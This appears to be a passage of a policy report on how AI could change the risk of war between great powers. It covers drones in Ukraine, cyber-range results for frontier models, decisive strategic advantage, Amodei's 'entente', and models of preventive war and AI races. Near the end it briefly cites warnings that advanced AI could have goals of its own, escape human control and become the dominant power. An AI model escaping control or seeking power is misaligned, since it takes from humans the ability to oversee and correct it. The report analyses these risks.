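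Very large shifts in the balance between attack and defence may matter more. Of the 67 wars between states since 1815 in the list Fearon used, 59 were between states that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. Distance makes attacking harder, though neighbours also have more to quarrel about. The strongest evidence for Jervis is nuclear weapons, which made conquering a great power almost impossible. No great powers have fought a major war with each other since acquiring them. Nuclear weapons also make any war riskier for leaders, so Fearon's own argument also predicts peace. But he hesitates to attribute the peace entirely to these weapons, because wars between great powers had been getting rarer since 1495.

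### Why the balance can change as both sides spend more

AI could shift the balance between attack and defence by an unusually large amount because software is easy to copy. Two rivals could multiply their drones or hacking attempts far faster than any state has ever multiplied its soldiers. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask whether attackers or defenders gain when both sides expand together.

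Their model of an invasion can be reduced to a front with ten sectors, each with room for at most one division per side. An attacker loses twice as many troops in a sector as the defender has there, and whatever remains breaks through. If each side has one division, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it puts 0.1 of a division in every sector. The attacker sends its whole division into one sector, loses 0.2 of it and gets 0.8 through. With three divisions each, the attacker gets 1.2 divisions through. With five each, the defender has half a division in every sector, and nothing gets through.

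Extra forces therefore help the attacker while the defender's line has gaps and help the defender once those gaps are filled. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in Germany's 1940 invasion of France. France did not extend its Maginot Line, a string of border fortresses, to cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. If France and Germany had both been able to spend twice as much, France might have been much harder to invade.

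Missiles fired at a ship don't follow this pattern. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping one missile, about ten of 100 missiles will get past 100 interceptors, and about 100 of 1,000 will get past 1,000. Filling the air with interceptors wouldn't stop them all, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough swarm of defending drones might close the gaps as soldiers do. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

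### On land

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that AGI will favour the defender in conventional war once more than one state has it. AGI would mainly improve firepower and the ability to find targets. An attacker has to expose itself by crossing open ground, while a defender can stay hidden. Fearon sees no reason why better targeting would help an attacker suppress the defence more than it would help the defender hit advancing troops. He also expects better mines that defenders can control remotely.

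The war in Ukraine is the best available evidence. Russia seized large areas in the first weeks after it invaded in February 2022, and that September Ukraine recovered some 12,000 square kilometres around Kharkiv, where the Russian line was thin. Both sides then dug in. Ukraine's 2023 offensive stalled in minefields. Russia gained less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2024 and again in 2025, and several hundred thousand of its soldiers were killed or wounded each year. At that pace, it would need about a century to take the rest of the country. Early in 2026 its main offensives were advancing by tens of metres a day.

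Small drones are a major reason for this. By many estimates they cause most of the casualties, and they threaten any vehicle within roughly 15 kilometres of the front. They have also let Ukraine hold long stretches of the front with very few soldiers, which in Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms means a defender can fill the line with a smaller army. Surprise attacks can still succeed where the line has gaps. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed a lightly guarded part of the border into Russia's Kursk region and took about 1,000 square kilometres within weeks, though Russia had recovered almost all of it by the following spring.

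This evidence is more about cheap drones than about AI. People still pilot most of them, although some now use software to follow a target over the last stretch after jamming cuts the radio link. Mines, artillery and air defences that keep both air forces at a distance also slow the attackers.

There are also good arguments that AI favours attackers. Drones that hunt supply trucks hurt defenders too, because soldiers in a trench need food and ammunition. In 2020 drones helped Azerbaijan conquer territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces that had no good defence against them. Fearon attributes that success to Azerbaijan adopting drones early. Defenders may still have the advantage once both sides have adapted, but an early adopter only needs to win before then. Fearon also accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the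 start of an attack on Taiwan.

Replacing soldiers with machines would also make war more likely, even if the offence-defence balance stayed the same, because governments would lose fewer of their own people. The prospect of a stalemate has deterred them partly because so many of their people would die in it.

There is perhaps a 70 per cent chance that AI will favour defenders on land when both sides have similar technology and time to prepare. The opening days of a war are much harder to predict, because the attacker chooses the time and place and can use weapons that the defender hasn't yet seen.

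### In cyberspace

Garfinkel and Dafoe also modelled the search for software flaws. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, with neither number above *N*. If the two search independently, the expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

If there are ten flaws and both sides search equally hard, the attacker ends up with an average of 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. AI that makes searching easier for everyone therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

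That end point may never arrive, because programmers keep writing new code. If the number of flaws doubles to 20 while each side's effort stays at ten, the attacker again has five usable flaws. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. If they have found all ten but fixed only eight, an attacker who searches thoroughly still has two ways in. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that an organisation that spends nothing on defence is worse off when attackers get better tools, however good the available defences are. In a great-power war, such an organisation might be running a port or a water supply.

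AI has become much better at cyberattacks during 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these ranges, which involves a 32-step attack on a company network, and succeeded in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains since AISI began testing, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then issued international warnings.

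AISI acknowledges that its test ranges have no active defenders, lack the defensive tools of a well-protected network and don't penalise a model for setting off alerts. If each of 32 steps in an attack had a 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender who could stop it, only 19 per cent of attacks would finish. With a 1 per cent chance per step, 72 per cent would finish. An attacker that can keep trying might accept either success rate, although each failed attempt could reveal its methods.

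Newer models have improved further. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category, Elite.

These results show that AI is quickly getting better at attacking, but they don't measure the offence-defence balance, which would require testing attackers against defenders with equally good models. Defenders can use the best models too, sometimes before criminals get anything similar. According to The Decoder, models that anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones. That head start is shrinking, and it matters little between great powers, whose governments don't have to wait for a public release.

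Attackers probably have the advantage for now. The most dangerous use of a cyberattack between great powers would be to blind the other side just before a conventional offensive. Fearon thinks a state that could clear its own networks of intruders while disabling its rival's command and targeting systems would gain a large advantage, at least briefly.

### Biological weapons

The outlook for defenders is worse with biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A pathogen can spread while scientists develop a vaccine and factories produce millions of doses. But this does little to help one great power conquer another, because the attacker would struggle to keep a contagious disease away from its own people and the victim could retaliate. These problems might not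 stop the small groups that Fearon worries about most.

### What a defensive advantage would do for peace

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders differs between drones, software and disease, so a single answer would obscure important differences. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether even a single answer for cyberspace is useful, since the aim should be to help defenders whatever the current balance.

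In the model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024), states do best when defenders have a strong advantage, because attacks are hard and a small army is enough to deter them. States do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they need expensive armies to keep the peace and wars are large when they come. A very strong advantage for attackers makes war likely, but the wars are shorter and smaller. If nuclear weapons and oceans now give the great powers something close to the best case, a moderate shift towards attack would do more harm than a comparison of the model's two extremes suggests.

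Among great powers, a stronger conventional defence would mostly protect places where nuclear threats are less credible, such as Taiwan. An invasion fleet would have to cross at least about 130 kilometres of water, and cheap sensors, missiles and drones would make that crossing more dangerous. But American ships coming to Taiwan's aid would face the same kinds of weapons. And if China took the island quickly, the advantage of defence would help China keep it. Jervis warned of this in 1978, and Russia's hold on about a fifth of Ukraine is an example. A defensive advantage therefore prevents war best when the defender is ready before the first attack.

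According to Fearon, kings in the eighteenth century could fight on their borders year after year because they were in little danger of losing their capitals. If AI made front lines almost impossible to break, leaders might again see border wars as safe. Nuclear weapons reduce this danger between great powers, because any war between them could escalate.

### When leaders get the balance wrong

Leaders act on what they believe about the balance, and they have often been wrong. In the bargaining example above, suppose that defence has the advantage and an attacker wins with a probability of 0.4. Each side then expects 30 from attacking, so any split that gives each side between 30 and 70 is better for both. If both wrongly put the probability at 0.65, each demands at least 55, so they find no deal and go to war.

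This is roughly how Jervis explains the rush to war in 1914. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced the general staffs that the side that moved first would win, even though trenches and machine guns now meant very heavy losses for attackers. Had the leaders known this, Jervis argues, they would have sent their armies to their own trenches, without needing to hurry. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* gives later examples of misplaced confidence in a quick victory, including Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and warns that AI could lead to the same mistake.

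A false belief that attackers have the advantage does not always lead straight to war. Fearon points out that Europe's generals favoured the offensive for more than two decades before 1914 without a war between Europe's great powers. He argues that the same belief made defeat look catastrophic, so leaders were careful until a crisis made waiting seem even more dangerous. Too much faith in defence can also be dangerous. In the 1930s, Britain and France expected another trench war and so saw less need to arm quickly, which helped Hitler.

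AI makes such mistakes easier, because its abilities change within months and states keep the best ones secret. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that deterrence depends less on the actual pace of progress towards AGI than on what leaders believe about it. Armies can study Ukraine to learn how drones affect a war on land, but no great power has yet fought another in cyberspace with the models of 2026. Governments therefore have to rely on tests like AISI's, in which nobody is defending the network.

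## Peace through one side's dominance

The balance between attack and defence matters much less when one side is far ahead. If AI gave one state weapons that no rival could match or survive, great-power war would end because only one great power would be left.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual terms for this idea. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination" (as given in Katja Grace, *Superintelligence 7*, 2014). Its holder could create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes this as a world with a single top authority, which can stop any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxes and borders. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could overrule.

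### From a lead to dominance

In the usual account, a state gets ahead in AI and widens its lead by using its AI for AI research. The state uses the better AI to grow its economy faster and build better weapons. Eventually it can disarm its rivals, or it is so strong that they give in without a fight.

The lead widens because the same delay leaves a rival further behind when progress speeds up. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, and AI's ability doubles every year on some suitable measure, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same delay makes the leader 64 times as capable. Whether the lead widens this way depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues contrast a world in which ability rises gently as states spend more with one in which it jumps. A small lead would be likely to have a large effect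 only in the second.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply published with Grace's summary, objected that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. He calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to a company taking over the world but a weak one to a great power doing so, because the United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output and could match all other countries combined with a threefold rise relative to them. That would take about seven years if its economy grew by 20 per cent a year and the others grew by 3 per cent, though its rivals could copy a great deal in that time.

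### A coalition of democracies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, calls it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. He expects the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents, and he concludes that the free world must gain that advantage first.

The best-known plan for using such a lead is the "entente" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself, so he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, build quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority to put pressure on them, while offering a share in AI's benefits to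 any country that supported it, until even its worst adversaries did better by giving up the contest. At best, Amodei wrote, the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the lead.

In the bargaining model, offering a rival benefits makes good sense. If the rival expects 15 from resisting and the coalition offers benefits worth 40, the rival should accept, provided it believes the benefits will continue once the coalition no longer needs its consent. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The comparison also shows the risk that a recipient will put civilian technology to military use. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. Medical and military AI have even more in common than civilian and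 military reactors do.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei is more worried than before, but he still wants the democracies to predominate in AI and still opposes selling chips to China. He now also wants them to use part of a lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. He worries more openly about the winners, too. He fears that democratic governments might turn an army of drones on their own citizens, because a handful of people could run one, and he counts AI companies among the possible threats.

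Amodei writes that a country without comparable AI would be as helpless against one that had it as mice at war with humans. He means this as a warning about China, but Chinese leaders have just as much reason to apply it to an American lead. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney says he thinks they would not trust a dominant United States to respect their sovereignty, since it has sometimes overthrown governments that challenged its interests. Washington could promise restraint, but nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. As a partial remedy, Delaney considers training the leading AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself.

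### Why a lead may not be enough

In slides for the Hoover Institution (2026), Fearon applies his argument about nuclear weapons to the United States and China. The two share no border and have no territorial disputes with each other, and neither can plausibly invade the other. He expects this to remain true almost regardless of which has the larger economy. Wealth used to matter much more. In the Second World War, the United States built roughly four times as many aircraft as Japan and eventually bombed it almost at will. A much richer United States could outbuild China by a wider margin and still face Chinese missiles aimed at its cities.

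According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), superintelligence can provide a decisive military advantage only if it can undermine nuclear retaliation. If that is right, dominance over the United States or Russia requires something close to a disarming strike, which is very unlikely before 2040.

Amodei suggests ways around the nuclear deterrent. AI surveillance and propaganda might let one country take over another without any moment that clearly called for a nuclear response. A nuclear state might also be afraid to use its weapons against an invading swarm of drones. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, finds it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities of whatever its controller wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. That seems the better forecast for countries where many groups compete to persuade the public. But an attacker might not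 need to win people over if it could leave them too divided to resist.

Slow adoption would also hold the leader back. Fearon points out that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms needs factories to build the drones and an army that can use them. If a new weapon takes five years to design, three to put into production and two to introduce into the army, making the design work ten times faster with AI would cut the total only from ten years to five and a half. Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Fearon therefore suspects that the greatest military gains will go to whichever state reorganises its defence industry best, which depends on politics as much as on AI.

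Espionage could also shrink a lead, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect it to make any advantage short-lived. In the example above, a rival that stole each new model one month after its completion would cut the leader's advantage from 64-fold to twofold. Delaney notes that the thief would still need chips to run the model. With a fifth as many chips as the leader, it could run only a fifth as many copies, and the leader would still be about ten times stronger if quality and quantity simply multiply. Theft therefore helps a state more if it already has plenty of computing power.

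### What the atomic monopoly could compel

Experts and officials often cite the American atomic monopoly of 1945–49 when they discuss superintelligence, according to the Modern War Institute. That monopoly is the best historical test of what a great power can do with a weapon no one else has.

Americans seriously discussed using nuclear weapons for dominance. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, one option was to build up the arsenal and then threaten or launch a first strike. Washington instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. Stalin rejected it because the United States and its friends could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

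The American nuclear monopoly did not make Stalin give much ground. Communists backed by Moscow took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Almost a year of supply flights defeated the blockade, which Stalin lifted in May 1949. That August the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modelled on an American design that its spies had stolen.

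The American nuclear monopoly may have prevented a worse conflict. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947, yet the Soviet army did not invade Western Europe, and Soviet pilots did not shoot down the planes supplying West Berlin. But the Soviet Union had just lost some 27 million people, so Stalin may never have intended to start another war.

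The bomb gave the United States so little power to compel other countries partly because it had few of them. It had about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but that this alone would not make the country surrender. The Soviet Union had lost ten times as many people in the war against Germany without surrendering.

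An AI lead might be harder to resist than the U.S. nuclear monopoly was, because a state can copy software far faster than it could make plutonium in 1946. The monopoly is therefore better evidence about the early stage of a lead than about a mature one. But by 1953 the United States had over a thousand warheads, about ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and it still accepted a stalemate in Korea.

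### How peaceful was 1991?

Amodei's "eternal 1991" refers to a milder kind of dominance, the kind the United States had after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, so no country had a decisive strategic advantage.

The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with one dominant power is both peaceful and durable. Great powers have often fought over who should lead, and a large enough gap in power removes this cause of war because no challenger can hope to win. Weaker powers also have less reason to arm against each other when the strongest state can settle their disputes. Relations among the great powers largely matched his expectations over the next two decades.

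Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the dominant power still fights wars, but against weaker states. By his count, the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Small states on bad terms with the United States no longer had a great power to protect them, so they had a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, and the United States had a reason to attack before they got them. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this argument well, although the weapons did not exist.

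Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right, because none of the wars Monteiro cites was between great powers. His argument bears more on how good such a peace would be, since a dominant state whose robots did the fighting might attack small states more often than the United States did. China's rise weakens Wohlforth's claim that the peace would last, because it brought back the prospect of great-power war within about 25 years, without any breakthrough in AI.

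### Who would control the winner

Bostrom sees advantages in a singleton, including an end to arms races, but notes that if it went bad, all of civilisation would go bad with it. When one state among many becomes tyrannical or stagnates, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better places. Under a singleton these remedies would not exist, and AI surveillance could make its rule permanent.

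If a dominant government has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny that nobody can remove, the chance that this has happened after 50 years is about 39 per cent. A 1 per cent yearly risk of great-power war gives the same chance of at least one such war over that period, but people have recovered from great-power wars, though a nuclear one might be an exception. The comparison depends on the guess of 1 per cent, which could easily be too high or too low.

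Fearon reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that if AI could give its owner almost unlimited power, racing to get it first would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. He cites a 2025 warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that a head of state or the leader of an AI project could create an AI workforce loyal to one person and use it to seize power.

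Losers may also keep resisting after they seem beaten. In 2003 the United States took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought in Iraq for more than eight years. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which ensures that its holder gets its way in the end, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it do so with negligible losses. With only a decisive advantage, the winner might still lose cities to a few of the loser's surviving warheads.

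Finally, the winner may not control its own AI. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), advanced AI systems are likely to have goals of their own, so trying to dominate the world with them could be a fundamentally flawed strategy. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become the dominant power. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects Amodei's plan because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

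An AI might also be less cautious than the American leaders of the 1940s. In Dialogue Review's retelling of Bostrom's argument, people hesitate to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. The leaders in Fearon's example, who care most about their first provinces, would rather keep 30 per cent of a region than take an even chance of getting all of it or none. An AI that valued every province equally would take the gamble.

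Amodei's answer to the danger of losing control is to use part of the lead for safety. That requires a lead long enough to spare some, and a government that will slow down when it is close to winning. Even if a state gets a decisive advantage, and has an 80 per cent chance each of getting there without a nuclear war, keeping control of its AI and then governing decently, the chance that all three go well is only about 51 per cent. The advantage itself is perhaps less than 10 per cent likely by 2040 if it has to cover the United States, China and Russia. Most of that chance comes from the possibility that AI will make possible some way around nuclear weapons that nobody has yet thought of.

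## Going to war for fear of falling behind

Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead in AI could cause a war even if no state ever gains one. A state that expects a rival to dominate it later may start a preventive war now, because the rival cannot credibly promise to use its future strength with restraint. Thucydides gave the best-known example when he traced the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

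### A deal the rising state would break

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives an exact condition under which fear of falling behind leads to war. For example, suppose states A and B dispute a region that yields 100 a year for ten years. A has a 0.5 chance of winning a war for it today, but only a 0.2 chance from next year because B is getting stronger. The winner takes all the remaining income, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 to A.

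To avoid this, B can give A the whole 100 this year. But next year B can expect 0.8 × 900 − 10 = 710 from a war, so it will not accept less than that. This leaves A with at most 190 of the later income, and perhaps only 170, its expected gain from fighting next year. The best peace B can credibly offer is therefore worth 290 to A, so A fights. Both would have done better by splitting the income equally every year, for 500 each, but B would break that deal as soon as it became stronger.

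Under Powell's condition, war breaks out when the rising state's gain in strength exceeds what the two sides save by staying at peace. If B waits a year, its value of fighting rises from 490 to 710. That gain of 220 exceeds the 20 that the two sides would spend on the war. With costs this low, a fall in A's chances of winning from 0.5 to 0.42 would be enough to cause war.

Now suppose both states have nuclear weapons and a war would cost each of them 500. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 500 = 0 to A, so A prefers any peace that leaves it something. The cost also makes B's promises more believable. B could expect only 0.8 × 900 − 500 = 220 from a war next year, so it could leave A up to 680 of the later income and still have no reason to fight. In this example, any cost above 110 per side prevents war.

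The same logic applies to a nuclear state that is losing an AI race. The damage its rival can do today deters it from attacking, even if it expects the rival's AI to be overwhelming in a few years. Deterrence could still fail in two ways. A might think it could wreck B's data centres without starting a nuclear war, or it might fear B's dominance almost as much as such a war. In the example, A loses only income, but real leaders would also fear for their independence. If A were certain that B would subjugate it after one more year, and counted this as a further loss of more than 200, it would fight even at a cost of 500. If the further loss were 600, for instance, waiting would be worth at most 100 − 600 = −500, while fighting now would be worth 0 − 0.5 × 600 = −300.

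Powell also describes a slower route to war, in which a state attacks because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If A had to spend 30 a year on deterrence for ten years, a war that cost 200 and ended the threat would look cheaper. An AI race with no end could create this kind of pressure, though war between nuclear states would hardly ever be the cheaper choice.

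### Preventive and pre-emptive attacks

A state attacks pre-emptively because it fears what will happen in the next few hours or days, not the next few years. Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967 is the usual example, although historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a pre-emptive war may be legal, but a preventive one usually is not.

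Powell shows that the two are closely related. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival a chance to strike first, which immediately worsens its prospects. In the earlier example of two equal states, waiting could cut a state's chance of winning from 0.65 to 0.35. The state would then lose 30, more than the 20 that peace saves.

Hidden missiles and a hotline can calm a crisis in which both sides fear a surprise attack. They do much less to weaken a motive for preventive war, which can last for years and does not depend on the rival planning an attack.

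### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Governments have considered preventive attack most seriously when a rival was building its first nuclear weapons. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes and sabotage, but Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify the risks of attacking. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

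This case supports the sceptics of preventive war. Even though China had no nuclear weapons yet, the United States thought the consequences of an attack would be too severe. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the one China tested used enriched uranium, so an attack might have hit the wrong plants. And the danger they feared was smaller than it looked, since President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

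In August 1969, during the Sino-Soviet border conflict, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The Nixon administration made clear that it would not welcome an attack. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing that October. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow meant to attack or only wanted to frighten China into talks. By 1969 China had tested a hydrogen bomb, and its bombers and medium-range missiles could probably have reached some Soviet cities.

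On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, shared no border with Israel and was busy fighting Iran, so Israel had little reason to fear retaliation. But Iraq then made its nuclear program secret and expanded its staff from hundreds to thousands, and outsiders learned the program's true scale only after the Gulf War of 1991. Scholars therefore disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened the attempt to build one.

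Israel also bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and no state has made such an attack on a nuclear-armed country. The closest parallel to an AI race between nuclear powers may be the early 1950s, when some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before its small arsenal grew. President Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954, although the United States was far stronger and its advantage was shrinking.

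An attack on a rival's AI programme could have an aftermath like the one in Iraq. Bombing a data centre would destroy its chips but not the engineers' knowledge, and copies of the models would survive elsewhere. The attacked state would probably hide its next data centres better.

### Why fear of catastrophe may not slow a race

A state that is afraid of falling behind can also race instead of attacking. If advanced AI might escape its makers' control, both sides would seem to have a strong reason to slow down. In Tan's model that reason fails, because an AI that escapes control would harm both states whoever built it. With the figures used earlier (a catastrophe that costs each side 100, a deployment cost of 1 and even odds that the AI is safe), the prize must be worth only more than 2 to justify going first, compared with 102 for a nuclear first strike. Those figures assume that the winner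 takes everything. Now let *V* be the value of AI, π the chance that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *S* the share of the benefits that goes to the side that comes second. The first state to deploy can expect benefits of (1 − *S*)π*V* and the other *S*π*V*, so going first is better whenever

(1 − 2*S*)π*V* > *I*.

Sharing the benefits helps little unless the split is nearly equal. If the second state gets 40 per cent, the threshold rises from 2 to only 10. To close the "suicide region", where states go ahead despite an expected loss, the second state would need about 49.5 per cent. The share has to be this close to half because the burden of going first is so small compared with the possible catastrophe.

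The result is worse if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a state believes that its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, that its rival's has only a 40 per cent chance, and that the rival will deploy anyway. The state will then go first even if AI is worth nothing to it, because this lowers its expected damage from 60 to 50 at a cost of 1. The larger the possible catastrophe, the stronger its reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning among the heads of leading AI companies, who justify moving fast by doubting their competitors' safety. He also expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because both sides would fear catastrophe more but coming second would be no better than before.

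All this depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead whatever the first state does. Tan defends this by saying that his model starts once the race is under way. The assumption is plausible for the last few weeks of a close race, when neither government has time to learn what the other will do. But in a race that lasts years, they have time to negotiate and to watch each other build data centres.

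Tan accepts that monitoring would help early on, because a state that knows its rival is far from finishing can take its time. Near the end, monitoring could make matters worse, since a state that learns it is about to lose has a reason to rush out an unsafe system. Such a state could also attack its rival, an option the model leaves out.

### Why a government might attack

Whether attacking a nuclear-armed rival over AI makes sense depends mainly on four quantities. Let *s* be the chance that the attack stops the rival from pulling ahead, *L* the loss from falling behind, *e* the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and *W* the loss from such a war. Ignoring smaller costs, the attack pays only if

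*sL* > *eW*.

An attack with a 30 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war is justified only if falling behind would be at least a sixth as bad as nuclear war.

Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI could lead leaders to make this calculation. He describes a state that attacks because it believes its rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. He calls this pre-emptive war, although in this report's terms it is preventive. He argues that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, so leaders might believe they were about to pass a point of no return.

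A fast AI race also makes promises between states less credible. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* attributes much of the trust between states to repeated dealings, in which a state that breaks its word can expect punishment later. A state far enough ahead in AI could sign a treaty today and ignore it in five years without fearing punishment. This is one reason Oscar Delaney doubts that Chinese leaders would trust a dominant United States. Satellite pictures let governments estimate the size of a rival's data centre but don't show which models are running inside, so leaders who fear the worst have little evidence to reassure them.

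### Why it probably wouldn't

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation, made the most detailed study of these pressures. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out their framework for judging when states would use force to gain AI's advantages or deny them to a rival. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has more time to catch up and less reason to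 attack.

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that states would attack. One is that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. This would make the expected loss from falling behind in the inequality much smaller. With the same 30 and 5 per cent as before, a leader who sees only a 10 per cent chance that a rival's AI will bring dominance would attack only if he thought being dominated was at least 1.7 times as bad as nuclear war.

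Another reason is that the attack might not work. Cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If the chance of success fell from 30 to 5 per cent, falling behind would have to be as bad as nuclear war to justify the attack. Governments can lower the chance of success further by spreading out and protecting their data centres and power supplies. Mueller has since made this kind of resilience part of a broader strategy, which *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends over trying to win the race.

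The last reason is nuclear risk. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also give the best counterexample, the Cuban missile crisis. The United States risked nuclear war over new Soviet missiles that its own defence secretary, Robert McNamara, did not think changed the strategic balance much. Leaders can therefore run great risks over a smaller shift in power than superintelligence might bring. But missiles 150 kilometres from Florida were a visible threat that frightened the public, and rows of computers in a warehouse in Inner Mongolia would have to look equally threatening to provoke a similar response.

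A state might also be content to come second. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies do the expensive work of reaching AGI, steal or copy the results, and then put them to better use. Bombing the laboratories would then make no sense, because it would destroy the research China hoped to use.

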